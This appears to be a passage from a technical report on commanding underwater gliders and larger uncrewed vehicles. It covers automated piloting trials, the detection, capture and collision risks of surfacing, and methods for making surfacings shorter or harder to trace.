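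An order can also be out of date by the time the glider uses it. Gliders sometimes get stuck near a waypoint, alternately falling short and overshooting, and the pilot sends a one-line command to head for the next one. If the glider ran the same command again a few days later, it could turn back towards a point it had already passed. The base station should rename the command file once the glider has collected it, but pilots following the guide still check for the file and delete it.

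A vehicle also keeps following its old instructions when a transfer of new ones fails. *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* reports that about 89% of transfers succeeded in preliminary trials, with a lower rate in bad weather. After a failure, a glider may turn around to reach a waypoint it has already overshot. The risk is greatest when its course aims to one side of the goal to allow for a current, because such a course soon goes out of date.

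Teams must also control who may send orders. Slocum's fleet software gives pilots individual logins with different levels of permission, according to Hydro International's *Glider Piloting Software Eases Slocum Management*. On a Seaglider base station, anyone who can write to the glider's folder can change its mission.

### Operations centres and automated pilots

The US Naval Oceanographic Office handles the workload by staffing a permanent watch. According to the U.S. Navy, its military and civilian pilots direct gliders by satellite 24 hours a day from Stennis Space Center in Mississippi. DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes the fleet as the largest in the world in its version of the same account. A photo caption in *From CONOPS to Kill Chains* (Strachan, 2026) gives the office's goal as more than 50 gliders deployed globally. If 50 gliders each called every six hours, a call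 would come in about every seven minutes. With a permanent watch, gliders don't have to wait for somebody to wake up or come to work, though each pilot still has only minutes per glider.

The UK National Oceanography Centre (NOC) has focused more on automation. In *Oceanids*, a talk on the NOC's command-and-control system, Lorenzo-Lopez and Harris said that pilots had to juggle many interfaces, "leading to human error", and that the approach did not scale. The system, called C2, brings different vehicles into one web interface and lets outside software pilot them, according to the NOC's *C2* page.

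In 2025 the NOC and Oxford let a planning program steer Slocum gliders in the North Sea. When a glider surfaces, the program takes its position and the forecast currents, simulates thousands of possible dives, and chooses a heading while the glider is still sending data. It then sends about a day's worth of waypoints, so the glider has a sensible course if later transfers fail. Because the program decides within the window, it can send orders during the same surfacing, which a pilot who needed forty minutes could not do.

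Three deployments covered 640 dives and just over 1,000 kilometres. The improvement in navigation was modest. In one deployment, the planner shortened the average path from 22.6 to 20.5 kilometres, a statistically significant difference. In another, its crossings took longer on average than crossings steered straight at the goal. Both methods ran under the automated system, so the trials do not show whether the planner steers better than a human pilot.

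The stronger result is that the system could handle routine surfacings for weeks. Near a wind farm off Scotland, strong tides carried one glider outside its safety area, where it surfaced 27 times, about a fifth of its surfacings. Each time, the program was set to aim it back at the centre without waiting for a pilot. Manual piloting makes up about 18% of the cost of a campaign, by the team's estimate, so automating it could save money as well as let pilots sleep.

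The pilots handed over control in stages. At first, the program wrote orders for a "shadow" copy of the glider, so pilots could inspect them without a real vehicle following them. Next, pilots checked the program's orders and sent them by hand. The program then steered by itself during working hours, with people taking over at other times, and finally ran day and night.

### What still needs a person

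In the 2025 trials, scientists chose where to sample. Pilots chose which dive settings the program could use and steered each glider to its working area before handing over control. The program then changed only the course, while the depth and number of climbs stayed fixed throughout a deployment. Near the wind farm, operators had the program steer straight at each goal for the first weeks because of operational concerns, and later let the planner take over. Some dives ended in faults that the program could not handle. It also could not guarantee that the gliders would avoid shipping lanes, and the team lists such a guarantee as future work.

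According to the 2025 piloting guide, pilots of gliders without such a system still do many small jobs themselves. They reduce the target depth before a glider reaches shallow water, free gliders stuck near a waypoint, request missing files, change memory cards and renew the limit on dives. Software could do most of these jobs, since they follow written rules. Deciding whether a glider with an unfamiliar fault should dive again is harder to automate, because the pilot has to judge from a few kilobytes of data whether it will come back up.

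People also decide what a fleet is for. *Marine Autonomous Vehicle Fleet Scheduling to Maximise Scientific Impact* (El Krari, Smith and Fox, 2026) describes a program from the British Antarctic Survey that assigns vehicles to research sites and schedules meetings with ships to change batteries. In computational tests, it scheduled dozens of vehicles in seconds and hundreds in a few minutes. Before the program can run, somebody has to give each task a number for its scientific value.

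## What surfacing risks: detection, capture and collision

While a vehicle is at the surface receiving commands, other people can see it, pick up its radio signal, haul it aboard or run it over. The glider sbu01 was exposed to these risks for about six minutes during its July call, and Redwing for at least twelve minutes during its December call. Oceanographers worry mainly about ships and fishing boats. Navies also worry about *counter-detection*, in which the party a vehicle is trying to avoid or observe detects it. That party may be deliberately searching with radar, cameras, radio receivers and sonar.

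### Radar

Radar detects a surfaced vehicle by the echo from whatever stands above the water. The curve of the Earth limits the range, which in normal air is at most about 4.1 × (√*a* + √*b*) kilometres, where *a* is the height of the radar and *b* the height of the target, both in metres. A ship's radar 20 metres up could reach a 30-centimetre antenna at about 21 kilometres at most, and an aircraft at 300 metres could reach it at about 74. The radar's height matters far more than the antenna's, since raising the antenna to one metre adds less than two kilometres to either figure.

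Actual detection ranges are shorter because the echo has to be strong enough to detect and stand out from the echoes of the waves. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so if a small mast returns an echo a hundredth as strong as a submarine periscope's, the same radar can detect it at only about a third of the distance, even on a flat sea.

Rough water helps hide a low antenna, but it also interrupts the antenna's link. In *Buoyant Cable Antenna Technology for Enhancing Submarine Communications at Speed and Depth* (1999), Thompson, Widmer and colleagues described a floating cable of antennas that a submarine could tow while staying deep. Even the thickest cable they considered would stand barely 5 centimetres out of the water. Using measurements from sea tests, they simulated a thinner one in the waves raised by an 8-knot wind. Each half-metre antenna was clear of the water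 for about a second at a time, then under it for somewhat longer. At one moment, five of the thirteen antennas in view were completely submerged and two more were partly submerged. Both radar detection of such a cable and its satellite link would therefore be intermittent. A Slocum holds its tail up in the air, which gives it a steadier link but also makes it easier for a searcher to detect.

Longer surfacings also raise the chance of detection. A typical marine radar turns about 24 times a minute, so it would sweep across sbu01 about 144 times in a six-minute surfacing. If each sweep had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of returning a visible echo, the radar would pick up at least one echo in about three surfacings out of four. But one echo is not enough to tell an antenna from a wave crest. Radars built to find periscopes scan quickly and pick out echoes that stay in place while those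 around them come and go.

Navies publish very little about how far away their radars can detect a periscope, and even less about the masts of small uncrewed vehicles. The ranges above are calculated from geometry and the 5 centimetres is a height, so none of these figures is a measured detection range. A planner without access to naval trials would have to measure the vehicle's radar echo, or assume that any radar above the horizon might detect it.

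The horizon does not limit satellites in this way. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, says that navies must assume satellites can detect a missile submarine on the surface, because the number of sensing satellites is growing so quickly. Those submarines are well over 100 metres long. The conclusion may extend to an XLUUV on the surface, but it is much less convincing for a glider that shows only its tail. The satellite would also have to pass over during the few-minute window, with its sensor pointed at the right patch of sea.

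### Sight and heat

A person with normal eyesight can make out detail down to about one minute of arc, the angle that a 30-centimetre object covers at one kilometre. A lookout might still notice a bright colour or a glint from farther away. Binoculars extend the range several times over, while waves, haze and darkness shorten it. Many research gliders are yellow, which makes them easier for recovery crews and anyone else nearby to see.

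Thermal cameras work at night, but they can detect only the parts above water, because a fraction of a millimetre of seawater blocks infrared. A glider that has just climbed from 900 metres may be several degrees colder than the surface, and sunshine can make a dry mast hotter than the sea behind it. Spray keeps a low antenna close to the water's temperature. The temperature contrast with the sea is therefore likely to be greatest on a large vehicle that rides high and stays at the surface long enough to dry out.

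### The radio signal

A vehicle taking a GPS fix only receives signals, so the fix doesn't reveal its position, but the vehicle can still be seen. In *Apparatus and method of radio communication from a submerged underwater vehicle*, a US Navy patent from the 1990s, O'Connell allows about a minute for the fix and notes that the vehicle can be detected for as long as it is above the surface.

Sending a report is riskier, because a receiver with a directional antenna can measure the signal's bearing. Bearings from two receivers in different places cross near the vehicle. At 50 nautical miles, an error of two degrees puts the position out by less than two nautical miles. Encryption does not prevent this, because it hides the content of the message but not the signal.

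German U-boats in the Second World War are the best-known example. Their headquarters directed attacks on Atlantic convoys by radio, so a boat that found a convoy reported it and kept reporting while others gathered. The Allies took bearings on these signals from stations ashore and later from the convoys' escorts, which could follow the bearing and attack the boat or force it to dive. The German navy shortened its reports to code groups that took well under a minute to send, but Allied equipment could display a bearing almost at once. Codebreaking also exposed many U-boats, but direction finding worked even in the months when the Allies could not read the messages.

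The case shows that a brief report can give away its sender's location even if the eavesdropper can't read it. It overstates the danger to a glider using Iridium, because the U-boats sent on short wave, which bounces off the upper atmosphere and can be picked up an ocean away. Iridium's much higher frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so an eavesdropper on a ship would have to be within about 20 kilometres of a low antenna. One in an aircraft at 3,000 metres could be about 230 kilometres away, if the receiver was sensitive enough. But a glider's call lasts much longer than the U-boats' short signals did. Redwing's file transfers alone can take more than four minutes, and an eavesdropper would need only a small part of that to take a bearing.

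### Noise

Surfacing can be noisy. A glider runs its pumps, a propeller-driven vehicle may change speed, and waves slap against any hull at the surface. Very little of this sound passes from the water into the air, according to Stefanick, so a searcher needs microphones in the water to hear it.

Small vehicles may be hard to detect by sound. Stefanick reports that the range of passive sonar, which only listens, seems to be shrinking for submarines of every kind, and that nuclear submarines have occasionally collided because neither crew heard the other. Better signal processing cannot fully compensate, because a system tuned to catch fainter sounds also raises more false alarms. Navies increasingly use active sonar, which sends out a pulse and listens for the echo.

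During the US Navy's Lanternfish exercise in 2026, the manufacturer Ultra Maritime detected uncrewed underwater vehicles with a passive sonar, then located them with an active sonobuoy, a floating sonar that aircraft drop into the sea. The account in Naval News, *Ultra Maritime Tests Integrated ASW and Counter-UUV Sonar System* (2026), is the company's own press release. It shows that the two methods can work together against such targets, but it omits the distance and the type of vehicle, so it is little help in estimating risk.

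Sonobuoys are most useful when searchers already know roughly where to drop them. A surfacing can reveal that area, even if the vehicle dives again before anyone arrives.

### What one detection is worth

Suppose a searcher sees an XLUUV dive and knows only that it can travel at three knots. After a time *t*, the vehicle could be anywhere in a circle of radius *vt*, where *v* is its speed, so the area to search is π(*vt*)², which quadruples when the time doubles.

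| Time since the sighting | Area at 3 knots (square nautical miles) | Area at half a knot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 28 | 0.8 |
| 2 hours | 113 | 3 |
| 6 hours | about 1,000 | 28 |
| 24 hours | about 16,300 | 450 |

The XLUUV could be up to 18 nautical miles away after six hours, and up to 72 after a day. The last column is for a glider, which is slower. A searcher has no more sea to cover six hours after sighting a glider than one hour after sighting the XLUUV. These figures ignore currents, which can carry a glider as fast as it moves through the water, but a searcher with a good current forecast can shift the search circle to allow for them.

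Whether the searcher can cover the circle depends on how soon the search begins. An aircraft that flies at 200 knots and can check a strip of sea one nautical mile wide covers 200 square nautical miles an hour. If it arrives an hour after the sighting, it can search the whole circle in about 12 minutes, even as the circle grows. If it arrives after six hours, the circle will grow by nearly 370 square nautical miles in the next hour, faster than the aircraft can search.

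The latest useful starting time is *S*/(4π*v*²), where *S* is the area searched per hour and *v* is the vehicle's speed. With these numbers, that is about 1 hour 46 minutes for the vehicle at three knots and 64 hours for the glider. Both figures favor the searcher, because the calculation assumes that the aircraft never misses a vehicle in its strip and that the vehicle never returns to water already searched. A one-mile strip may also be too wide for a quiet vehicle under water.

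Speed therefore helps protect a vehicle after it is detected, but gliders are too slow to benefit much. Protection also depends on who made the sighting. A patrol boat that spots an antenna 5 kilometres away can reach it in six and a half minutes at 25 knots, which is roughly how long sbu01 spent at the surface. If an analyst finds the same antenna in a satellite image a day later, and it belonged to an XLUUV, the vehicle could be anywhere within an area of 16,300 square nautical miles.

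An image of a surfaced vehicle may be useful to an opponent who never finds the vehicle. It would show that somebody is operating one in the area, and the opponent could respond by moving ships, postponing a test or placing sonar in the approaches.

### How regular surfacings reveal a track

A second detection helps a searcher more than the first, because the two together give a course and an average speed. Suppose the XLUUV surfaces at midnight and again at 06:00, 18 nautical miles to the north-east. The searcher can guess that it will surface at noon, another 18 miles along the same line. If its course changes by no more than 20 degrees either way and its speed by no more than 10 per cent, it should surface within an area of about 45 square nautical miles. With only the 06:00 sighting, the searcher would have to cover about 1,000 square nautical miles.

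The searcher also knows when to look, which is just as useful. An aircraft can spend the morning elsewhere and arrive shortly before noon, when the vehicle will be easiest to see and about to transmit. If the vehicle surfaces as expected, the searcher can use this third position to predict the fourth more accurately.

Glider missions are often this regular, and Redwing once steered for the same point for 18 days. The forecast fails if the vehicle turns after diving or changes its surfacing interval, but these measures also create difficulties for the pilot, who also needs to know when the next window will be.

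### Captured at the surface

The clearest case of a capture at a planned surfacing was in December 2016, when a Chinese boat took a US Navy glider from international waters in the South China Sea, off the Philippines. The survey ship USNS Bowditch was nearby and about to recover the glider when the Chinese crew reached it. *Underwater Drone Incidents Point to China's Expanding Intelligence Gathering*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the capture as intentional and says that China returned the glider only after a diplomatic exchange.

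The seizure shows that a government willing to accept a diplomatic quarrel can take a surfaced glider in front of its owner. It is poor evidence about detection, because a Chinese naval vessel had been following Bowditch. Its crew could watch a large ship prepare to pick something up, so they did not need to spot a small antenna among the waves or trace a satellite call. A glider hundreds of kilometres from any ship would have been much harder to find, but if someone had found it, there would have been no witnesses.

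In January 2018 the Houthi movement released a video of its divers off Yemen with a REMUS 600, an AUV made in the United States. The video shows that the group had the vehicle, but not whether it had surfaced on schedule, broken down or become entangled in something, so the case is not evidence that a check-in failed.

### Found adrift

Fishermen have found far more underwater vehicles than navies are known to have seized. In Indonesia, they recovered gliders of the same type at least three times between 2019 and 2020, according to TWZ's *Chinese Underwater Sea Glider Drone Caught By Fisherman In The Philippines*. The Standard's *Underwater surveillance drone recovered in Indonesia linked to China* reports that the defence analysis firm Janes identified the one from Selayar Island, in South Sulawesi, as a Chinese Haiyi ("sea wing").

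More finds followed in the Philippines. Three fishermen found a vehicle about nine kilometres off the province of Masbate on 30 December 2024, according to The Star's *Philippines recovers suspected Chinese submarine drone* (2025). GMA News' *Suspected underwater drone recovered off Pangasinan waters* (2025) reports that at least six had been found in the country by May 2025, and that another turned up off Pangasinan in August. Xavier's *Alleged Chinese underwater drone recovered off Palawan, Philippines* reports that fishermen found a four-metre vehicle off Palawan on 28 September and that it went to the coast guard the same evening.

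The Maritime Executive's *Philippine Fishermen Catch Another Underwater Spy Drone* describes visible corrosion and a damaged nose on the Palawan vehicle, which suggests that it had been out of action for a while. TWZ leaves open whether the Masbate vehicle was working or had stopped somewhere else and drifted in.

Drifting is the more likely explanation for most such finds, because a drifting glider is visible for much longer than a working one. A healthy glider that surfaces three times a day for ten minutes is visible for half an hour a day. A failed glider adrift on the surface is visible for all 24 hours, so passers-by have as much time to find it in one day as in 48 days of normal work. Redwing was adrift for four months, and it would have needed about 16 years of normal surfacing to be visible for as long.

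Fishing gear is another possible explanation, since a net or line can catch a working vehicle under water. One Spray probably lost its tail fin that way. The finds show that a vehicle designed to float when it fails, so that its owner can recover it, may be picked up by someone else first. They are not evidence that brief planned surfacings are especially dangerous, because neither explanation has much to do with check-ins.

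RUSI says that Chinese fishermen who find a foreign vehicle can receive a life-changing reward. By offering such rewards, a country with a big fishing fleet can search a large area of sea without sending warships.

The finder gets the hardware and perhaps the stored data, but may not learn who sent the vehicle. The Palawan vehicle carried a serial number and Chinese characters reading "seawater salinity sensor". A Philippine Navy spokesman quoted by GMA News put the likelihood that China had deployed some of the earlier finds at 55 to 80 per cent. Even knowing for certain who sent a vehicle would not establish its purpose because, as RUSI points out, the same ocean measurements are useful for both climate research and submarine warfare.

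The finds continued in 2026. Militarnyi's *Indonesian Fisherman Catches Chinese Underwater Drone in Key Shipping Strait* reports a drone caught in the Lombok Strait, east of Bali. Investigators found surveillance equipment in it and no explosives. *China's secret underwater surveillance system* (Alsaker, 2026), published at the end of May, linked a recent Indonesian find, possibly the same one, to a Chinese network for monitoring important sea passages. If so, the owner lost some secrecy as well as an instrument, because the place where a vehicle turns up can hint at what the rest of the network is monitoring.

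### The chance of a collision

Ships do not have to be looking for a vehicle to end its mission. The oceanographer Lucas Merckelbach worked out the odds for the German Bight, a busy part of the North Sea only 20 to 30 metres deep. His model, which Merckelbach (2011), in *Glider*, presented to other glider operators before its journal publication in 2013, divides the sea into squares one kilometre across. The chance of a collision while crossing one square is

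*p* = *ρT* × (*B*/*L*) × *ψ*.

Here *ρT* is the expected number of ships in the square during the crossing, *B* is the width of a ship, *L* is the width of the square, and *ψ* is the chance that the glider is too shallow for the ship to pass over it. If one 20-metre-wide ship passes through each hour, and the glider takes an hour to cross and stays shallow throughout, the chance of a collision is 2 per cent.

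Merckelbach took his traffic data from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which larger ships broadcast their position, course and speed. He downloaded positions every five minutes throughout July 2010 and found between 0.8 and 2 ships an hour in each square kilometre of the shipping lanes.

He then allowed for the water that a moving hull pushes aside, which can carry a glider out of the way. He treated the hull as a stretched circle and calculated the flow around it. The ship's effective width was 0.48 × e^(−*length*/100 m) of its real width, or about 18 per cent for a ship 100 metres long and 6 or 7 per cent for a ship 200 metres long. For the traffic as a whole, he used roughly a tenth of the real width.

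To check the formula, Merckelbach reconstructed the ships' tracks in a computer simulation and sent many simulated gliders back and forth among them, removing each one that a ship hit. The results below appear to be for a single crossing of a 40-kilometre route.

| Assumptions | Formula | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Full ship width; glider always shallow enough to hit | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| Reduced width; glider always shallow enough to hit | 0.96% | 0.85% |
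| Full ship width; glider shallow 55% of the time | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Reduced width; glider shallow 55% of the time | 0.52% | 0.44% |

The formula and the simulation agree closely, so a planner can use the simpler of the two to draw a risk map. Both rely on the same flow calculation, which changes the estimated risk about eightfold, and their agreement does not confirm that calculation. If that calculation is right, each crossing is fairly safe, although twenty crossings at 0.44 per cent each would carry a combined risk of about 8 per cent. If ships do not push gliders aside as the model predicts, the same twenty crossings would probably include a collision. AIS also misses many small boats, because only larger ships and passenger vessels have to carry it.

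In water this shallow, much of the danger comes from ships passing over a submerged glider. In deep water, a Seaglider moving vertically at 10 centimetres a second takes about five minutes in total to descend through the top 15 metres and climb back through them. With ten minutes at the surface, it would be within reach of a deep-draught ship for about 15 minutes of a five-and-a-half-hour cycle, or 4 to 5 per cent of the time. For the same traffic, its collision risk would be about a twelfth of that in the German Bight. Most of this smaller risk comes from the time at the surface, so a longer surface window there makes a collision noticeably more likely.

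A collision can also damage the vessel. A glider weighing 50 or 60 kilograms is no threat to a large steel hull, but it can break through the fibreglass hull of a craft travelling faster than about 15 knots. An operator willing to risk the glider still has to consider the people on board such a craft.

### Choosing where to come up

Operators can reduce the risk of a collision by choosing quieter places to surface, but a submerged vehicle's exact position is uncertain, so it may come up somewhere busier than planned. Jimenez, Bays and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimizing Unmanned Underwater Vehicle Surfacing Using a Poisson Process* that vehicles usually surface after a fixed distance, which depends on the quality of their navigation, and that this can bring them up in heavy traffic. They propose choosing the surfacing points and the route together. A US patent granted in March 2026,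 *Planning of unmanned underwater vehicle surfacing events*, describes the same approach in detail.

The planner starts with a map of past traffic, again from AIS. For each possible surfacing point, it calculates the chance that no vessel will come within a chosen distance while the vehicle is at the surface. If *N* is the average number of vessels expected within that distance in that time, this chance is e^(−*N*). The patent's example uses a radius of 500 metres, five minutes at the surface and a minimum chance of 0.7, which allows an average of 0.36 vessels. That limit is loose because it accepts a 30 per cent chance of a vessel within 500 metres, though most of those vessels would pass without hitting anything.

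Next, the planner allows for navigation error, which grows with the distance travelled under water. If the error is 5 per cent of that distance, a vehicle that has gone 40 kilometres has an even chance of being within 2 kilometres of its estimated position. The planner blurs the traffic map to match and recalculates the chance. A quiet spot beside a shipping lane is then rated as riskier after a long dive than after a short one, because the vehicle is more likely to miss it and come up in the lane.

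The planner scores each leg of the route by dividing its length by the blurred chance that the patch of sea at its end is empty. A 40-kilometre leg to a point with a chance of 0.7 scores about 57, the same as a 51-kilometre leg to a point with a chance of 0.9, so the planner would add up to 11 kilometres to reach the safer point. It rejects any route with a surfacing where the chance is below the minimum, then searches the rest for the lowest total score, including a penalty for extra surfacings.

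The patent tries this on an area 150 kilometres square.

| Navigation error, as a share of distance | Surfacings | Route length |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 136 km |
| 10% | 3 | 144 km |
| 20% | 7 | 160 km |

With a navigation error of 10 per cent, the vehicle surfaced the same number of times but took a longer route to reach quieter water. At 20 per cent, it surfaced several times in quick succession before passing busy areas, so that its position estimate was more accurate when it had to surface near them. These errors are deliberately large. A vehicle with a good navigation system and an error of 0.1 per cent would need to surface at most once on this route.

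According to the patent, earlier planners sometimes achieve a lower average risk, but they surface more often, travel further and can include one very dangerous surfacing because they set no upper limit on the risk of each one. The evidence for the new method is a calculated example, not a sea trial. The method can also fail to find an acceptable route when navigation is poor, and the operator must then accept more risk or a smaller safety radius. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Towards Low-Risk Surfacing of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Baldoni, Turner and colleagues, 2026) covers surfacing among maritime traffic.

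This kind of planning times surfacing by the need for a position fix and the density of traffic. It does not account for when a pilot might want to intervene, so it is incomplete for a vehicle that also needs orders. Good navigation increases the conflict between checking in and avoiding collisions. A vehicle that can cross the whole area without a fix has no navigational reason to surface, so every check-in adds a collision risk that the planner would have avoided.

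Past traffic also cannot show for certain what is overhead at a given moment. In O'Connell's patent, the vehicle listens before it communicates and cancels a planned contact if it detects too much noise from other craft. This should reduce the risk of both collision and detection, although a drifting fishing boat with its engine off might make too little noise to trigger a cancellation. Each cancellation also lengthens the time between contacts. If the pilot ashore hears nothing at the scheduled time, they cannot tell whether the vehicle is waiting for a ship to pass or has collided with one.

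## Making a surfacing shorter or harder to trace

In July, sbu01 spent most of its six minutes at the surface waiting for a keystroke that never came. A vehicle that took a position fix, sent a short message and dived could leave the surface in little more than a minute. If a ship's radar has a one-in-a-hundred chance of an echo on each sweep, the shorter stay cuts the chance of at least one echo from about three in four to one in four. But the pilot would not have time to read the report and answer it before the vehicle dived. Other ways of hiding a check-in also reduce human control, though not always in the same way.

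### Short messages instead of long calls

An Iridium Short-Burst Data message from the vehicle can hold a position, a battery reading and a few fault codes. Messages to the vehicle are smaller, at 270 bytes, and one exchange takes about ten seconds under a clear sky, according to Ground Control's *About Iridium*, a vendor's guide. Sending Redwing's course file would take five messages, or about 50 seconds. Iridium's *Enhanced Short Burst Data (for U.S. Government)* describes a version for US government users that carries 4,095 bytes each way, so the same file would fit in one message. That version also encrypts the sender's identity and location, but an eavesdropper could still take a bearing on the signal.

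As with a Seaglider's command file, an order can arrive in the first exchange only if the pilot wrote it before seeing the report.

Seaglider pilots can also shorten an ordinary call. APL-UW documents a setting that limits the transfer to the command file and leaves all the data aboard for later. The glider can still receive $QUIT, but the pilot no longer gets the log needed to confirm which settings the glider used on its last dive. Cutting call attempts from five to one saves up to four minutes of waiting between attempts. But at sbu01's recent success rate of 82% per dial, a glider that tried only once would miss nearly one check-in in five.

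Getting a position fix also takes time. The example settings require an estimated error below 10 metres and at least eight satellites. A pilot who can accept a rougher position can relax both requirements.

### Showing only an antenna

A vehicle can keep most of its hull underwater and raise a mast. This leaves less for a lookout or radar to find, but a mast moving through the surface makes a wake, so the vehicle has to slow down. The mast also has to be tall enough to clear the waves, which is hard to achieve on a vehicle built to fit in a torpedo tube.

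Physical Sciences Inc., an American company, built a folding mast for such vehicles. According to the developer's figures in the Navy SBIR/STTR Transition Program's *Rapid Reconstitution of Communications and Compact Hardware Solutions*, the mast can link to satellites, and to ships up to 12 nautical miles away, in conditions up to Sea State 2, when waves are no more than about half a metre high. In a 2022 trial on a vehicle 12 inches across, the mast communicated beyond the horizon. The trial used external connections for power, data and radio, so it showed that the antennas work on a small rolling hull, but not that the vehicle could run them by itself. The company had yet to test the system under the vehicle's own control or under pressure.

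A glider has no separate mast to raise, but its pilot can choose how high it floats. Less buoyancy keeps the antenna lower and makes the call more likely to fail. With APL-UW's example settings, a Seaglider that completes a dive without a successful call then increases its buoyancy to the maximum. If a pilot had set it to float low for concealment, one failed call could therefore make it float as high as possible.

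Towing an antenna lets the vehicle stay deeper. In O'Connell's patent, the vehicle climbs to a set depth and slows almost to a stop so that a small buoy on a cable can float up. Because the vehicle still drifts slowly up or down, the cable needs enough slack for about a minute of contact. If the vehicle sinks at 10 centimetres a second, that is 6 metres. The vehicle then drives off and pulls the buoy under.

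Submarines have towed larger buoys at useful speeds. In the mid-1970s USS Richard B. Russell towed one with a hinged whip antenna at up to 15 knots and kept two-way radio contact, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications. FAS's *AN/BRT-6* describes a satellite buoy that the US Navy fitted to three submarines in the 1980s, which gave them fairly fast links from a useful operating depth. These trials show that a submerged vessel can hold a two-way link while moving, but they are weaker evidence for a small AUV, which has far less power to drag a cable. Brooke Ocean Technology, which was developing a winch and tethered antenna for uncrewed vehicles, announced a follow-on US defence order worth $705,000. Its general manager promised "on-the-fly" mission changes in the announcement, carried by the business-development body NBEDC, but this was a sales claim rather than a trial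 result.

A floating cable can carry many small antennas in case waves cover some of them. In a simulation by Thompson and colleagues, at least eight of 50 antennas were clear of the water almost 99% of the time. Those 50 antennas would take up about 75 metres of cable, and the cable might need another 300 metres or more to reach the surface from a submarine's normal depth. A cable that long is practical for a submarine, and perhaps for an XLUUV.

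The Royal Navy (2025) announced in August that it had communicated with Excalibur, its 12-metre XLUUV, while the vehicle was submerged on the other side of the world. Such a link needs either an antenna or relay above the water or a signal low enough in frequency to penetrate the water.

### Listening without answering

A vehicle that only receives gives an eavesdropper no signal to trace. Iridium sells a broadcast service whose receivers can be set never to transmit. Ground Control, which makes such a receiver for soldiers, says the device sends no acknowledgements. An underwater vehicle would still need its antenna above the water, where radar or a lookout could find it.

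Very low frequencies remove even that exposure. Whelan, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation of In-Theater VLF Communications to Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, calculate that a 20-kilohertz signal weakens by about 5 decibels per metre of seawater, so each metre removes roughly two-thirds of the remaining power. A sensitive receiver can still pick it up a few tens of metres down. The vehicle can receive the signal with a small loop antenna, but it cannot reply the same way because efficient transmission needs an antenna closer in size to the two at the Cutler station in Maine, each nearly 2 kilometres across.

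The same team, which included engineers from a US Navy laboratory, proposed bringing the transmitter closer. A ship a few tens of kilometres away would use a balloon or helicopter to hold up an antenna. They estimated that 10 kilowatts at 10 kilometres would give about the same signal as a megawatt at 1,000 kilometres. In one version, several vehicles receive the order, combine their replies using sound or light, and send one vehicle to surface somewhere safe. The team simulated this but did not test it at sea.

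These broadcasts are slow. FAS's *Submarine Communications Shore Infrastructure*, a US Navy plan from the mid-1990s, gives a rate of 50 bits a second for each channel. At that rate, Redwing's course file would take three and a half minutes to send, and a 20-byte recall code about three seconds. The Navy sent its messages in a sequence that normally lasted two hours, so a vehicle that listened for only a few minutes could miss its order unless it was set to listen at the right time. For submarines too deep to receive this broadcast, the Navy used a still lower frequency, which penetrated several hundred feet of water. It carried so little data that the Navy used it as a "bellringer", to tell a crew to come shallower for the full message. The Navy closed both of the stations that transmitted at this lower frequency in 2004.

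A pilot can therefore recall a listening vehicle at much less risk of revealing it, but without knowing whether the recall worked. If the pilot broadcasts a recall at noon and hears nothing by evening, the vehicle may be on its way home, it may have missed the order, or it may have sunk. Repeating the broadcast makes the order more likely to get through, but the pilot still can't tell whether it did. If each broadcast had an independent 80% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three did would be 99%. The actual chance is lower because a vehicle with a flooded receiver will miss all three.

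Because orders are repeated, the pilot should word them so that the vehicle can safely receive them twice, such as "dive to 800 metres" rather than "dive 100 metres deeper". Each order also needs a serial number and a signature, or an opponent could record an old recall and broadcast it again.

The pilot can get an answer by including a deadline in the order, such as "surface and report by 18:00". In a single transmission, the vehicle then confirms that it received the order and reports its condition. If no report arrives by 18:00, the pilot knows that something has gone wrong, but not what.

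### Buoys that transmit after the vehicle has left

During the Cold War, US submarines released buoys that played a recorded message of up to five minutes to nearby patrol aircraft. Patton's *The Case for Submarine CSD1 Expendables* describes these buoys and a later design that stays connected to the submarine by nearly two miles of optical fibre, which allows two-way contact for dozens of minutes. After the submarine cuts the fibre and leaves, the buoy can keep sending large files loaded beforehand. An XLUUV at three knots would run out two miles of fibre in about 35 minutes, or sooner if it released the buoy at great depth.

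Lockheed Martin (2010), which was developing buoys of this kind, argued that coming up to periscope depth makes a submarine easier to detect and can greatly delay its messages. The company had an interest in saying so, but Patton makes a similar case from experience as a submarine captain in *New Submarine Comms at Speed and Depth Devices*. He estimates that a buoy already loaded in its launcher could make contact within a few minutes, about ten times faster than coming up to use a mast. He also warns that an opponent who locates the buoy's signal could aim homing weapons at that position. Listening through the buoy instead of sending reduces this danger and makes the battery last longer.

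Patton proposes using the fibre only to check that the buoy has a link, then cutting it and having the buoy transmit after a delay. In an hour, an XLUUV at three knots can get up to three nautical miles away, and a searcher who cannot tell whether the delay was one hour or six has to allow for 18 nautical miles. A glider is too slow to get far in an hour.

A delayed buoy gives the pilot an old report and no way to answer it. If the buoy sinks or its radio fails, the vehicle will have already left, so it won't detect the failure and send another. The vehicle could also run out of buoys. Patton mentions a planned stock of about 100 for a crewed submarine, which would last 33 days at three check-ins a day, and an XLUUV would have less room for them.

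### Time, weather and place

Darkness hides an unlit vehicle from lookouts but not from radar. APL-UW lists a strobe setting for newer Seagliders that can make the glider flash whenever it is at the surface. A pilot who wants concealment has to turn the strobe off and remember to turn it on again before recovery.

Weather is harder to use, because the seas that best hide a surfaced vehicle may be too rough for a call. A vehicle that waits for suitable weather needs a deadline for surfacing in any conditions, or the gap between check-ins has no upper limit.

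Moving to a quieter place also takes time. A 10-kilometre detour takes a glider about 11 hours and takes an XLUUV travelling at three knots less than two hours. For a glider, it will often be better to choose quiet surfacing points when planning the route than to divert later.

### Irregular schedules

Varying the interval makes the next surfacing harder to predict. The searcher who saw an XLUUV at midnight and 06:00 had only about 45 square nautical miles to watch around noon. If the interval could vary from four to eight hours, the likely area grows to about 200 square nautical miles, and the searcher has to watch it from 10:00 to 14:00. The average interval is still six hours, but an order that just misses one window may have to wait eight hours for the next instead of six.

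The pilot can know a vehicle's random-looking surfacing times in advance if the vehicle and the shore computer generate them from the same secret number. Anyone who captures the vehicle and extracts the number could predict its remaining schedule, so each vehicle in a fleet needs its own number. In *Chirps, Clicks, and Neural Nets*, Strachan describes a similar principle in signals that look random to anyone without the shared starting conditions. He also lists irregular bursts, directional antennas and lower power among the ways to make a transmission harder to detect.

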